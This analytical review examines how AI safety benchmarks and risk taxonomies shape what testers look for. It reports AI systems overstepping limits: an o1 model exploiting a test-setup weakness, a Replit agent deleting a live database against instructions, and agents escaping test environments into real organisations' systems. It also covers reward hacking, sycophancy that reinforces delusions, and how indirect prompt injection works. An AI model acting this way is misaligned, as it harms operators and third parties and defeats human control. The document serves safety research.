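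For AI, researchers could build an office assistant with 20 known failures and split them evenly between two lists. One group of testers would get list A, another list B and a third no list, so each failure would be listed for one group and omitted for another. Suppose testers find a certain leak 40% of the time when it is listed, 25% when they have no list and 10% when their list omits it. The leak is the same in all three groups, so its difficulty cannot explain the differences. The gap between 25% and 10% would measure how much a list narrows testers' search, and the gap between 25% and 40% would measure how much it helps them find what it includes.

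The group without a list should see no taxonomy, unlike Porter and Votta's unaided reviewers, who did. All testers should describe what they find in their own words, because a form with a menu of categories is itself a list. Judges who don't know which group a report came from would then decide which reports describe the same failure. Testers should hand in their notes before any meeting, so the researchers can distinguish failures nobody noticed from those somebody noticed but the team dropped.

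If testers without a list find 3 unlisted failures on average, with a standard deviation of 1.5, the experiment would need about 36 testers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 2. Detecting a fall to 2.5 would take about 140 per group. Researchers could run many more trials with AI models as the red teamers, although the results might not apply to people or to the next generation of models.

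Ten testers with a list might each find as many unlisted failures as ten testers without one, but all find the same few. Individual scores would not show this overlap, so researchers should also count the distinct failures each group finds in total. The overlap would also affect capture–recapture estimates.

A fourth group could search freely for the first half of the time and get the list only for the second half, which is the order that seems to work for clinicians. If this group found as many unlisted failures as the testers without a list, and nearly as many listed ones as the testers who had it from the start, the trade-off between coverage and openness would be smaller than it looks.

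Researchers also need to test separately how payment affects what testers report. Everyone in these studies had roughly the same reason to report whatever they saw, but a company preparing for a benchmark gains from fixing listed failures and gets no credit for fixing others. If researchers paid half of each group for every failure and the other half only for listed ones, they could tell whether testers overlook unlisted failures or see no point in pursuing them. Better training might help with the first problem but not the second.

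### Groups choosing between platforms

In *The Quest for QWERTY* (2009), Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan tested whether groups get locked in to an inferior standard. Participants repeatedly chose between two competing platforms whose value to them depended on who else used each one. In 60 runs of the game, no group got stuck on the inferior platform, even when it had a substantial head start.

This result is striking because a head start decides the contest in Arthur's model. But the participants, unlike Arthur's adopters, chose repeatedly, so a mistake in one round did little harm and they could correct it in the next. The experiment is therefore better evidence that people can abandon a poor standard than that they would never adopt one.

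Larger groups have done much worse in a related game, which John Van Huyck, Raymond Battalio and Richard Beil described in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure* (1990). Each player picks a number from 1 to 7, and everyone's payment depends on their own number and the lowest number in the group. Each player earns $1.30 if all pick 7 and $0.70 if all pick 1, but a player who picks 7 when somebody else picks 1 earns only $0.10. In groups of 14 to 16, the lowest number soon fell to 1 and stayed there, although every player could see that all would be better off at 7. When the same two people played together repeatedly, most pairs reached 7.

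A risk list is more forgiving than this game, where one player who stays at 1 ruins the outcome for the whole group. A laboratory that moves to a better list can still compare its results with everyone else who has moved. The difference between large groups and pairs is probably the more useful part of the finding. It agrees with Farrell and Klemperer's view that two users can predict each other's moves far more easily than many can. Four or five leading AI laboratories might manage to switch together where hundreds of small companies, each waiting for the others, would not.

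Neither experiment includes the main obstacles to changing a risk list. The players had no archive of old results to lose, no filters to retrain and no law that referred to the old platform. They could also learn fairly easily from their payments which outcome was better, while laboratories can disagree for years about whether a new set of categories is an improvement. Testing only for the old categories could make that disagreement worse, because laboratories would collect little evidence of what the old list misses.

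A closer test would have groups of different sizes build up scores under one list before researchers introduced another. Some groups would know exactly how much better the new list was, and others would have to spend part of their earnings to find out. If the informed groups switched and the uninformed ones kept the old list, funding open-ended testing might do more to move people away from a poor standard than funding crosswalks.

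## Surveys of what AI safety tests cover

Several research groups have surveyed published safety tests to see what testers chose to look for. Their counts leave little doubt that testing concentrates on familiar failures, but it is much harder to tell whether shared lists of risks are the reason.

### What 210 benchmarks test

Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 benchmarks in *How should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, the largest count so far. They counted any effort to prevent or reduce harm from AI as safety, so the sample includes tests for bias and privacy as well as jailbreaks. They searched preprints and the main conferences on machine learning, language processing and AI ethics until new papers stopped adding new patterns, which happened after 160 benchmarks. They then coded 50 more to make sure. This is a sensible way to find out what kinds of practice exist,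 but it is less suited to measuring how common each one is, because the sample is neither random nor complete.

The team sorted the benchmarks by whether safety testers are aware of the risk and whether anyone has good evidence of how the failure occurs. They call the four combinations the Rumsfeld matrix, after the US defence secretary who made "unknown unknowns" famous. Each benchmark had one coder, and a second author checked the result.

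| Are testers aware of the risk? | Is it well understood? | Benchmarks | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 170 (81%) | Toxic answers to a fixed set of prompts |
| Yes | No | 33 (16%) | Automated searches for new jailbreaks |
| No | Yes | 5 (2%) | Driving models that meet unfamiliar scenes |
| No | No | 2 (1%) | Harmful behaviour that emerges when agents interact |

The five benchmarks in the third row test problems that machine learning researchers have documented well but safety testers mostly ignore. One such problem is distribution shift, in which a model performs worse on data unlike its training data.

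The 33 benchmarks in the second row are only partly open-ended. Yu and colleagues' examples include GPTFuzz and WildTeaming, which generate new attack prompts automatically. These tools can discover new ways to make a model misbehave, but people chose in advance what kind of misbehaviour to look for. Only the two benchmarks in the last row found kinds of failure that nobody had anticipated. In one of them, language models wrote the test questions.

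That last number was bound to be small, because benchmark designers must decide in advance what counts as a failure, and once a surprising failure has its own benchmark, a coder could reasonably call it known. Open-ended red teaming often leads to an internal report or a bug fix instead of a benchmark paper. The matrix is therefore good evidence of how narrow benchmarks are, but weaker evidence about safety testing as a whole.

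More worryingly, only 72 of the 210 benchmarks (34%) list the risks they leave out. No single benchmark has to cover every risk, but anyone combining several needs to know which risks each one omits.

The format of the tests also limits what they cover. Yu and colleagues found that 186 benchmarks use fixed data and 143 test only a single exchange between user and model. A single-exchange test cannot detect manipulation that builds up over twenty messages, even if "manipulation" is one of its categories.

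### Well-covered categories with large gaps

In *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, Li, Fung and colleagues (2026) compared 40 benchmarks published between April 2023 and March 2026 with ten risk categories drawn from earlier surveys. One author recorded which risks were each benchmark's main subject and which it touched on incidentally. Three AI models then flagged doubtful entries for review, though the team says this does not replace a second human coder.

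Nine benchmarks deal mainly with the dangers of several agents interacting, seven with memory, six with loss of control, and six with privacy. Five focus on prompt injection, five on tool misuse, four on harmful requests, four on misaligned goals, and three on harm to an agent's surroundings. Robustness here includes behaving safely when a user rewords a request and not letting an early mistake spread through later steps. It was one of the ten categories, but no benchmark is mainly about it, so a named risk can still lack a dedicated test. Seven benchmarks do touch on it.

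The totals also make some categories look better covered than they are. Seven benchmarks cover memory, and the six devoted to it all test whether an attacker can tamper with what an agent remembers or looks up. But an agent can also forget an instruction such as "ask before deleting anything" in ordinary use, when a conversation grows too long for the model to process at once and the software summarises the earlier part. No benchmark in the review tests for this, although it has already happened to a real agent. All three benchmarks on harm to an agent's surroundings use robots in simulated households, which leaves out most of the damage an agent could do to other software.

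Li and colleagues found both gaps by also recording how each benchmark works. Counting categories alone would have missed them. Of the 40 benchmarks, 34 run in sandboxes (isolated test environments), and only six examine dangerous tendencies in the agent itself, such as resisting shutdown. All six appeared in 2025 or 2026, so coverage can widen fairly quickly once researchers take an interest.

### Comparing lists with real harms

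Concentrating tests on the same risks is a problem only if the serious failures involve other risks. In *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025) compared the risks that developers mention with harms that have occurred. In July 2024, they downloaded about 461,000 model cards, the documents in which developers describe their models, from the sharing site Hugging Face. Only 64,116 had a section on risks, and 96% of those sections were exact copies of others.

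The researchers then sorted three sets of material into the same seven categories: the developers' 37,401 mentions of risk, 967 risks from MIT's AI Risk Repository, and 869 cases from the AI Incident Database, which collects news reports. A language model did most of the sorting for the model cards and incidents. In a check of 50 developer risks, its labels matched human labels 84% of the time.

Bias and toxic content accounted for 44% of developers' mentions but 27% of recorded harms. Capability failures accounted for 37% of developers' mentions and 24% of recorded harms. Malicious use, such as deepfake fraud, made up only 4% of developers' mentions, compared with 22% of recorded harms and 17% of researchers' risks. Researchers gave socioeconomic and environmental harm far more attention than either of the other sources did. It made up 18% of their risks and 4% of recorded harms.

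None of these sources is a neutral measure of what matters. News reports cover sudden, visible harms more than slow ones, so the researchers may well be right to worry about unemployment before it shows up in an incident database. Rao and colleagues counted copied text, which gives a few popular model cards a lot of weight. A model card is also not a safety test, and a developer might leave fraud out of it because fraud seems to be the user's fault.

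Even so, a missing category is unlikely to explain the large difference between 4% and 22%. The best-known research taxonomies already included malicious use, but most developers either didn't consult one or didn't apply it. Rao and colleagues recommend that developers use risk taxonomies as "cheatsheets", and in this case using them more may help correct the blind spot.

*Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills*, the August 2026 study of workplace risks, started from jobs instead of incidents. Its researchers gave a language model descriptions of 2,078 job tasks and asked what could go wrong if an AI agent did or assisted with each one. This produced 8,356 scenarios, and the researchers added 233 real cases. Workers who reviewed a sample from their own occupations rated the scenarios 4.03 out of 5 for plausibility.

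The largest category in the resulting taxonomy was "erroneous actions", in which an agent misreads data, gives bad advice or carries out a task wrongly. It made up 31% of the generated scenarios, but only two of the ten established classifications in the comparison fully covered it. Nine of the ten fully covered discrimination, whereas none of the lists testers are most likely to use has a category for social bias. The gaps that appear in such a comparison therefore depend heavily on which lists it includes.

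The 31% figure comes from scenarios a language model imagined, and real workplaces may be quite different. The method also missed a whole category of risk, even though it did not start from a ready-made list of harms. None of the 8,356 scenarios fell under geopolitical and security risks, a category that exists only because the researchers added real cases.

A smaller study gives more reassuring evidence about lists written by experts. In *Child Safety in Generative AI*, Kong (2026) drew up six hazard categories from five guides for parents and professionals, then searched two incident databases for cases the guides had missed. A keyword search found about 250 incidents, of which 90 were relevant, and most of those fitted the existing categories. This is less impressive than it sounds, because categories such as "harmful content" and "mental health" are so broad that few incidents could fall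 outside them and because, as Kong points out, the databases mostly contain extreme cases.

Kong also used 13 incidents from education to test Llama Guard, Meta's safety filter. A language model wrote five harmful prompts for each incident, and 37 of the 65 prompts concerned cheating or other academic dishonesty. Three versions of the filter each caught 48% to 51% of the harmful prompts. All three, for example, let through a request for the answers to science questions before an exam.

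Llama Guard 3, which supplied two of the three versions, was trained on MLCommons's hazard categories, which don't include cheating. This is probably the clearest case in these studies of an omission from a list leading to a gap in a safeguard. But the test was small and used artificial prompts from a single subject, and some people would say that schools, not safety filters, should deal with cheating. A filter also has to learn from the labels its developers provide, while a human tester can decide to look for something else.

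### What testers lose without a shared list

Li and colleagues also tested 12 AI models on four of the agent benchmarks to see whether all four would rank the models in the same order. AgentHarm tests whether an agent will carry out harmful tasks. AgentDojo and InjecAgent test prompt injection by hiding an attacker's instructions in material the agent reads. ODCV-Bench tests whether an agent breaks rules to reach a performance target. The table gives the share of unsafe results for five of the models.

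| Model | AgentHarm | AgentDojo | InjecAgent | ODCV-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 4% | 100% | 0% | 24% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 6% | 100% | 0% | 12% |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 4% | 50% | 0% | 36% |
| Grok 4.20 | 74% | 40% | 2% | 67% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Not completed | 92% | 42% | 16% |

Grok 4.20 was the least safe model on AgentHarm and ODCV-Bench and the safest on AgentDojo. Li and colleagues measured overall agreement between the tests with Kendall's W, which is 1 when every test ranks the models identically. The result was 0.10, below the 0.25 that four random rankings would give on average, so there was no sign of agreement.

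Not all of this disagreement comes from the lack of a common list. The four benchmarks cover three different risks, and a model that refuses to help a criminal may still obey instructions hidden in an email. A shared taxonomy would not make those rankings match, nor should it. The InjecAgent ranking also barely distinguishes the models. Of the 11 that completed all four benchmarks, ten had no failures on InjecAgent, and Grok failed one case out of 50.

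The two prompt-injection benchmarks make a fairer comparison because they test the same risk. Practically every attack in AgentDojo succeeded against GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, while none in InjecAgent did. A company checking whether one of these models resists prompt injection could get either answer, depending on the benchmark. Agreeing on a risk category would not solve this problem, since both benchmarks already use the same one. The testers would also have to agree on the attacks, the tools the agent can use and the scoring.

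Li and colleagues propose a common set of eight to ten benchmarks that would together cover every risk category, along with a shared taxonomy and common ways of measuring results. This would make models much easier to compare, but it would also standardise test formats, which are harder to change later than category names. Yu and colleagues are more cautious, and warn that even their own proposed severity scales could lead to "premature standardization".

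A shared list of risks is most clearly useful for tracking them over time. Jaworski and Sutton (2026), in *The AI Risk Observatory*, used a language model to find and classify statements about AI in 9,821 annual reports from UK-listed companies. They sorted the risks into ten fixed categories, which let them track each category from year to year. Misinformation and deepfakes appeared as a risk in one report in 2020 and in 162 in 2025, or 10.4% of that year's reports.

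Jaworski and Sutton checked whether the ten categories had left anything out by giving the model 100 passages about AI risk and letting it create its own labels. The model labelled 96 of the passages and produced 107 different labels. Many were near-duplicates, such as one for exposure to AI fraud and another for the risk of fraud using generative AI. Jaworski and Sutton judged that labels like these would be impractical for tracking risks over time without more work. A count of "AI fraud" could fall just because the model had started using a different label for it.

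They then merged the 107 labels by hand into eight themes. Six matched fixed categories directly, and the other two, data governance and model ethics, were close to existing ones, so no major theme was missing from the fixed list. This is evidence against narrowing, at least for a list of ten broad categories, but it comes from companies' annual reports, not from safety tests. The people who merged the labels had also written the fixed list, which may have made them more likely to see themes that fit it.

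The choice of method seems to affect what researchers find, since someone using only the free labels would have overlooked a common category. Four of the fixed categories, including operational and technical failures, did not emerge from the free labels. Yet when the model worked from the fixed list, it identified operational and technical failures in 24.2% of all the 2025 reports, making them the third most common risk. The sample of 96 passages may have been too small for the category to emerge, or the free labels may have described the same failures by their consequences.

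Even with fixed categories, results can depend on who or what assigns the labels. Jaworski and Sutton compared the model's labels with a person's by dividing the number of labels both used by the number either used. If the person chose cybersecurity and the model chose cybersecurity, regulation and reputation, the score would be one third. The average for the risk categories was 0.33. The researchers attribute much of the difference to the model adding labels that were often valid. An organisation that switched from human to automated labelling could still easily mistake the extra labels for a rise in risk.

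A list can also be too coarse to track much. In a usability test for *Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills*, 26 workers each classified five workplace risks. With the seven-category taxonomy from MIT's repository, they almost always found a suitable category, but 52% of their choices were "AI system safety, failures, and limitations". An organisation using that taxonomy could report that the categories cover nearly every risk while learning very little about which risks are growing.

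### Did shared lists cause the gaps?

If shared lists cause narrow testing, benchmarks that follow one should be narrower than benchmarks that do not. In the review of 210 benchmarks, 170 test known and well-understood risks, but only 79 of the 210 explicitly base their definitions or measures on an established framework, a regulation or a societal standard. At least 91 of the 170 therefore test such risks without an explicit outside standard.

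That makes it hard to attribute most of the concentration to official lists. Informal influence is harder to rule out, because researchers may copy categories from an earlier benchmark without citing the framework behind it.

The published totals do not show whether the 79 benchmarks with an outside standard are any narrower than the rest. If all 79 test familiar risks, then 69% of the benchmarks without a standard do too. At the other extreme, the 79 could include all 40 benchmarks outside the familiar group, and the shares testing familiar risks would be 49% with a standard and 100% without. Yu and colleagues released their coding of every benchmark, so someone could calculate the real shares fairly quickly. A difference would still not prove that standards cause narrowing, because researchers who prefer familiar risks may also be more likely to look for a standard to cite.

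The agent benchmarks are another reason for doubt. According to Li and colleagues, their designers worked largely independently and made inconsistent assumptions about attackers. OWASP's list for agents came out only in December 2025, near the end of the study period. Yet most of these benchmarks use sandboxes, and none focuses on robustness. Something other than a common list for agents must explain these similarities.

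Ease of measurement is the most obvious possible explanation for what the tests cover. Yu and colleagues observe that most benchmarks use predefined prompts "optimized for ease of measurement". Robustness takes more work to test. Li and colleagues recommend at least five rewordings of each test case and repeated runs, so a benchmark with 100 cases, five rewordings and three runs of each would need 1,500 runs instead of 100. A small university group might reasonably choose to study something else.

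Funding and law could produce similar patterns. If a foundation pays for tests of biological weapons risks, more of those tests will appear whether or not any list mentions them. Law can also broaden testing. AIR 2024, a benchmark that Yu and colleagues examined in detail, takes its categories from eight government regulations and 16 company policies. Of three earlier benchmarks, the most comprehensive covered only 71% of those categories, and the omissions included automated decision-making and discrimination against protected groups. The list based on outside rules exposed these gaps, but it would help much less in finding a risk that neither regulators nor companies had thought of.

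These explanations predict different patterns of coverage. If difficulty of testing is the main cause, risks that are hard to measure should go untested even when they are on a list, as robustness does. If funding matters most, tests should mainly cover the risks that grants fund work on, and if law matters most, coverage should differ between countries. The clearest sign that a list narrows testing would be failures that are easy to test for but go untested and have no category. Cheating may be an example, since Kong could test for it with single prompts and found that earlier safety evaluations had covered it comparatively little. But many testers may not think of cheating as a safety problem.

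The causes can also work together. MLCommons left social bias out of AILuminate because it was hard to measure with the benchmark's test format. If other developers adopt AILuminate's list without asking why bias is missing, they inherit a gap they might have been able to fill.

### What a before-and-after comparison would need

A stronger study would track published safety tests from several years before a taxonomy's release until well after it. The earlier data are needed because taxonomy writers tend to choose harms that are already attracting attention. If interest in those harms was already rising, researchers who simply compared the two periods would attribute the existing trend to the taxonomy. Drafts also make it hard to date when a taxonomy could first have influenced testing. MLCommons published its first list of hazards about eight months before AILuminate, and its contributors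 knew the categories even earlier.

Such changes are hard to interpret. For example, Rao and colleagues compared model cards up to 2022 with those up to 2024 and found that the share of risks concerning malicious use had risen fourfold, to 4%, while the share concerning misinformation had fallen to about a third of its earlier level. Over the same period, the number of model cards grew from about 32,000 to 461,000, and many more models began to handle images and sound. The researchers think those newer models probably explain the rise in malicious use. The figures would look much the same whether a taxonomy released during this period had a large effect or none.

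A comparison group would help separate a taxonomy's effect from wider trends. Suppose 40% of agent privacy tests include some open-ended searching before a privacy taxonomy comes out, and 25% do afterwards. If the share also falls from 40% to 35% among agent memory tests, which have no new taxonomy, then 5 points of the 15-point drop in privacy tests probably reflect a wider trend. The remaining 10 points would be a reasonable estimate of the taxonomy's effect if nothing else, such as a new law, affected privacy testing at the same time.

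The coders should not know when each test appeared. Like the red teamers in the proposed experiment, they should describe what they see in their own words before using any categories.

Researchers would have to compare the number of tests as well as the percentages. If testers published 100 tests before the taxonomy's release, 30 of them for unlisted failures, and 300 afterwards, 45 of them for unlisted failures, the unlisted share would fall from 30% to 15% even though the number of such tests grew by half. The taxonomy may have attracted new testers without diverting anyone from open-ended work, so the lower share alone wouldn't show that testing had narrowed. Researchers could check by following the same laboratories over time to see whether those that adopted the taxonomy cut back on other searches.

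The study would have to be large. In Yu and colleagues' sample, 19% of benchmarks fall outside the familiar group. Detecting a drop from 19% to 10% with 80% probability would take about 240 tests from before the release and 240 from after, and a comparison group would add many more. A study of that size would probably miss a drop of a few points.

MLCommons published a draft agent privacy taxonomy in October 2026, but the taxonomy's benchmarks are not due until 2027. This may give researchers a good opportunity to record what privacy testers look for before there is an official score to aim at.

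## AI failures reported before the lists had a category for them

Nobody has yet run that kind of before-and-after study, but there are dated records of individual failures. It is usually possible to find out when someone first described a failure in public, when a major list added it, and when researchers published a reusable test for it. The time between the first description and the list entry shows how long the failure stayed outside the lists. These dates can't establish how long it went untested, because a laboratory may have been looking for it privately.

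Three well-documented examples are indirect prompt injection, agents that act outside their assigned task, and chatbots that reinforce delusions. These cases are well known partly because they caused trouble. A failure that harmed nobody and got its own category within weeks would attract little attention, so cases chosen with hindsight probably exaggerate the usual delay between report and category. The delays below are counted from calendar month to calendar month and could be off by a few weeks.

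### Instructions hidden in what a model reads

People had known since September 2022 that users could override a chatbot's instructions by typing new ones. In February 2023, *Not what you've signed up for*, by Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues, described indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker puts instructions in a web page or an email. An assistant that reads the text on a user's behalf may obey them as if they came from the user, so the attacker doesn't have to use the assistant.

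OWASP published the first edition of its top ten for language model applications that August. Prompt injection was first on the list, and the entry included the indirect form, so the delay between report and category was six months. The timing was lucky, since OWASP happened to be writing a new list that summer.

The first standard test for indirect prompt injection came ten months after the attack was reported. Yi, Xie and colleagues released it in December 2023 with *Benchmarking and Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Language Models*, and found every model they tried vulnerable to some degree. InjecAgent and AgentDojo, which test agents, followed in the first half of 2024.

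NIST was slower than OWASP. Oprea and Vassilev released a draft of NIST's attack taxonomy on 8 March 2023, less than two weeks after the paper on indirect injection. The draft's contents page has no heading for any kind of prompt injection. NIST took comments until the end of September. The final edition, by Vassilev and colleagues, came out in January 2024, 11 months after the paper, with separate sections on direct and indirect prompt injection.

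### How NIST's list changed between 2019 and 2026

NIST has published five versions of this taxonomy, counting drafts, which makes it a useful record of how fast one list can change.

| Version | Months since the previous one | Main additions |
|---|---|---|
| October 2019 (draft) | – | Poisoning, evasion and "oracle" attacks |
| March 2023 (draft) | 41 | Headings for backdoor poisoning and property inference |
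| January 2024 | 10 | A separate taxonomy for generative AI, including prompt injection |
| March 2025 | 14 | An index with identifiers, an entry for misaligned outputs, a section on agents |
| November 2026 (draft) | 20 | A separate index of attacks on agents |

*A Taxonomy and Terminology of Adversarial Machine Learning* (Tabassi, Burns and colleagues, 2019) was the earliest version of NIST's taxonomy. It combined more than a dozen surveys into one tree. Its categories include poisoning, which is corrupting a model's training data; evasion, which is altering an input so that the model misjudges it; and oracle attacks, which are sending a model queries to learn about it or its training data. NIST took comments for less than seven weeks, but the document was still a draft when its replacement appeared more than three years later.

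By then the subject had grown so much that a search for papers from 2021 and 2022 alone returned more than 5,000, according to Oprea and Vassilev. They added headings for backdoor poisoning, in which corrupted training data makes a model respond to a hidden trigger, and for property inference, in which an attacker infers general facts about the training data. They expected to update the document regularly, and NIST has done so.

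The March 2025 edition, by Vassilev, Hamin and colleagues, has less than a page on the security of agents, but agents are the main subject of the draft that NIST announced 20 months later.

The 2024 edition of NIST's taxonomy has a heading for "abuse violations" under indirect prompt injection. The 2025 edition calls this type of harm "misuse", and its index lists the general entry for prompt injection under it but not the indirect one. Anyone who had sorted indirect attacks by the attacker's goal would have had to reclassify some of them. The identifiers introduced in 2025 should make such changes easier to trace, and NIST gave consistent communication as one reason for adding them.

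These revisions are evidence against lock-in, at least for the entries on a voluntary list. But the list's scope has hardly changed. In 2019 Tabassi and colleagues excluded design flaws, biased data and other unintentional causes of failure, because their subject was attacks. The 2023, 2024 and 2025 versions contain similar exclusions. This limit is sensible for a taxonomy of attacks, and there is no sign that NIST kept it because of inertia. But it meant the list had no entry for an agent that does serious damage without anyone attacking it.

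### Agents that act outside their task

OpenAI published an early example in the September 2024 system card for its o1 model. During a security exercise, the intended target failed to start, and the model used a weakness in the test setup to get the answer in a way the testers had not planned. In July 2025, an agent from the software company Replit deleted a live database while building an application for the investor Jason Lemkin, who had told it to make no changes.

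The incidents of 2026 were more serious. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies disclosed over the summer that their models had left testing environments and broken into the systems of real organisations. Many of the companies' researchers thought there could have been hundreds or thousands of similar escapes.

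NIST had already noticed that its incident guidance might not cover such events. Its notice for a workshop in May 2026 described incidents in which AI systems are "both targets and sources of risk". The workshop slides, NIST's *AI Incident Management*, outlined one planned line of work on attacks against AI and another on misuse and malfunction. The summer's events probably made the matter urgent, but NIST was already discussing it.

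In October, NIST, NSA and CISA defined an "SI control incident", SI being the agencies' term for AI. An event has to meet three conditions:

- One or more agents take significant actions.
- Neither the operator nor an attacker directed the agents to take them.
- The actions compromise limits that the operator set, explicitly or implicitly, to define the task or keep humans in control.

A control incident can happen during development, testing or ordinary use, and it doesn't have to affect anyone outside the organisation. The agencies also defined a "near-miss", in which no control incident occurred but there was a foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

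They needed a new term because the established one, "cybersecurity incident," treats the system as the target, while in a control incident the AI system is the source. Federal law defines a cybersecurity incident as an event that endangers information or an information system, or that breaks the law or a security policy. If a developer's agent breaks into another company's computers, the victim has an obvious cybersecurity incident to record. The developer's own systems may be undamaged, even though the developer has most of the evidence about why the agent did it.

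A developer could perhaps record such an event as a breach of security policy under the old definition. But the record would not show whether an agent had acted on its own or an employee had broken the rules, and the two need different responses.

NIST, NSA and CISA explain that the two kinds of incident overlap only in part. The table applies their definitions to some invented cases.

| Event | Cybersecurity incident? | SI control incident? |
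|---|---|---|
| A thief copies a developer's customer records | Yes | No |
| An agent testing one company's system breaks into another's without instruction | Yes | Yes |
| An agent asked to compare prices makes a large purchase without permission | Not necessarily | Yes |
| An agent obeys instructions that an attacker hid in an email and sends out private files | Yes | No |

The last row follows from a footnote in the guidance. When an attacker uses prompt injection, the agencies count the agent's actions as "instructed", even though the operator never wanted them. If the agent sent out the same files without an attacker's prompting, that would be a control incident. Investigators may therefore have to work out the cause before they know which category applies, and an organisation's first reports could easily end up in the wrong category.

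The new term's meaning is not entirely settled either. In a press release on 20 October, NSA (2026) described control incidents as actions "with real-world impacts" that fall outside the user's intent. The guidance refers to the operator's limits and does not require an effect on outsiders. If an agent broke a rule inside a closed test and harmed nobody, a company following the guidance would count it, while one relying on the press release might not. The agencies have also left a common severity scale for future work, so two companies could report the same number of incidents even if one company's were far more severe.

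More changes are likely. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a notice from early November, lists an update to the agency's general guide to cybersecurity incidents as an area for future work.

Researchers tested for this failure long before it had a federal definition. In September 2023, Ruan, Dong and colleagues published *Identifying the Risks of LM Agents with an LM-Emulated Sandbox*, which used a language model to imitate the tools an agent would control. They wrote 144 test cases in which a user's instructions left out something important, and even the safest agent failed in 23.9% of them. OWASP's first list had included the broader category of excessive agency a month earlier, and a closer match, "Rogue Agents", followed in December 2025.

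The category's late arrival therefore doesn't show that researchers had overlooked the problem. Companies lacked an agreed way to record real incidents, and that gap probably matters more than a missing test once agents are in wide use.

### Chatbots that reinforce delusions

On Christmas Day 2021, Jaswant Singh Chail entered the grounds of Windsor Castle with a crossbow, intending to kill the Queen. At a sentencing hearing in July 2023, prosecutors described his messages with a companion chatbot on the app Replika. When he told it he was an assassin, it replied that it was impressed. The judge later concluded that he had been psychotic at the time.

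A month after that hearing, the Danish psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard published an editorial titled *Will Generative Artificial Intelligence Chatbots Generate Delusions in Individuals Prone to Psychosis?* He thought it plausible that they would. The warning was specific, but it appeared in a psychiatric journal, where people who design safety tests were unlikely to see it.

NIST's *Generative AI Profile*, published in July 2024, has a risk category called "human-AI configuration" that includes overreliance and emotional entanglement. Chail's conversations could go under that heading, but a tester who read the entry would have little reason to write a prompt from someone who believed he was an assassin.

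The problem became widely known in 2025. That April, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the model had become sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company explained that its standard evaluations had looked good and that users in a small trial seemed to like the update. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI launched the update anyway. None of the evaluations it used to decide on a release tested for sycophancy.

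This episode is unusually direct evidence of how a missing category can matter. The testers noticed something despite the missing category, but they had no score for their unease, and OpenAI gave more weight to the measures that had scores. The evaluations were OpenAI's own, however, so the episode shows what can happen with any fixed set of measures, whether or not other companies share it. Sycophancy is also a broader problem than reinforcing delusions.

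Published tests appeared at about the same time. In April 2025, Moore, Grabb and colleagues included messages from imaginary people with delusions in *Expressing stigma and inappropriate responses prevents LLMs from safely replacing mental health providers*. One message came from someone convinced that he was dead. In September, *The Psychogenic Machine*, by Au Yeung, Dalmasso and colleagues, introduced a more specialised benchmark. It tested eight models on 16 scenarios, each with 12 user messages so that a delusion could develop gradually. In 51 of the 128 conversations, the model never offered a safety intervention, such as suggesting that the user seek help.

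OpenAI announced in October 2025 that it would add mental health emergencies other than suicide, including psychosis and mania, to its baseline safety tests for new models. AILuminate's twelve categories include suicide and self-harm but not delusions, and its single-answer format is poorly suited to testing for delusions that build up over a long conversation.

### Comparing the delays

| Failure | First public report used here | Entry in a list | Reusable test |
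|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect prompt injection | February 2023 | August 2023 (6 months later) | December 2023 (10 months later) |
| Agents acting outside their task | September 2024 | Broad entry 13 months earlier; closer match 15 months later | September 2023 (12 months earlier) |
| Chatbots reinforcing delusions | July 2023 | Broad entry 12 months later; one company's own tests 27 months later | September 2025 (26 months later) |

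These figures depend heavily on the starting date. The specialised test for delusions appeared only five months after the GPT-4o update, and OpenAI's new category six months after it. The longer delays are counted from Chail's hearing, which provided the first public evidence, but most of the industry started paying attention only with the update. For agents, counting from the Replit deletion cuts the wait for a closely matching entry from 15 months to five.

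The order of events is more reliable than the exact delays. For both delusions and agents, researchers published tests before the lists had closely matching entries. Testers evidently don't always need a category before they look for a failure, which counts against the strongest version of the claim that lists narrow what testers look for. But these were research benchmarks that no company had to pass. Tests that developers must run for an official grade are more likely to be developed only after a list includes the failure.

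The delay for prompt injection may have been short partly because the security profession already had organisations whose job was to collect new attacks. Delusions didn't fit neatly into either psychiatry or software testing, and testing for them properly required long conversations. Three cases are too few to show that these factors explain the difference in delay, but the explanation fits the survey evidence that tests concentrate on failures that are easy to measure.

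### Failures that lists named first

Some lists have described problems well before they occurred. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Amodei, Olah and colleagues, named five ways a learning system could cause accidents, using an imaginary cleaning robot as its example. The robot might knock over a vase because going around it would take longer, which the paper calls a negative side effect. It might earn its reward for a tidy room by covering up the mess, which is reward hacking. The other three problems are unsafe experimentation, behaviour in unfamiliar surroundings, and the difficulty of supervising a system when checking its work takes a lot of time or effort.

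Six months later, Jack Clark and Amodei described a clear case of reward hacking in *Faulty Reward Functions in the Wild*. OpenAI had trained a system to play a boat-racing game that awarded points for hitting targets along the course. The boat learned to circle in a lagoon, hitting the same targets repeatedly, and scored about 20% more than human players on average without finishing the race. This mostly confirmed what researchers had seen in simpler programs for years.

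*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) appeared 17 months after the list and turned several of its problems into small puzzles. In one, an agent had to reach a goal without pushing a box into a corner where it would be stuck for good. Neither of the two learning systems tested handled the puzzles satisfactorily. The Replit agent's deletion of a database, nearly eight years later, was also an irreversible side effect. The box puzzle could give early warning of the general problem, but a developer would still have needed a separate test to find out whether a coding agent would obey an instruction not to touch live data.

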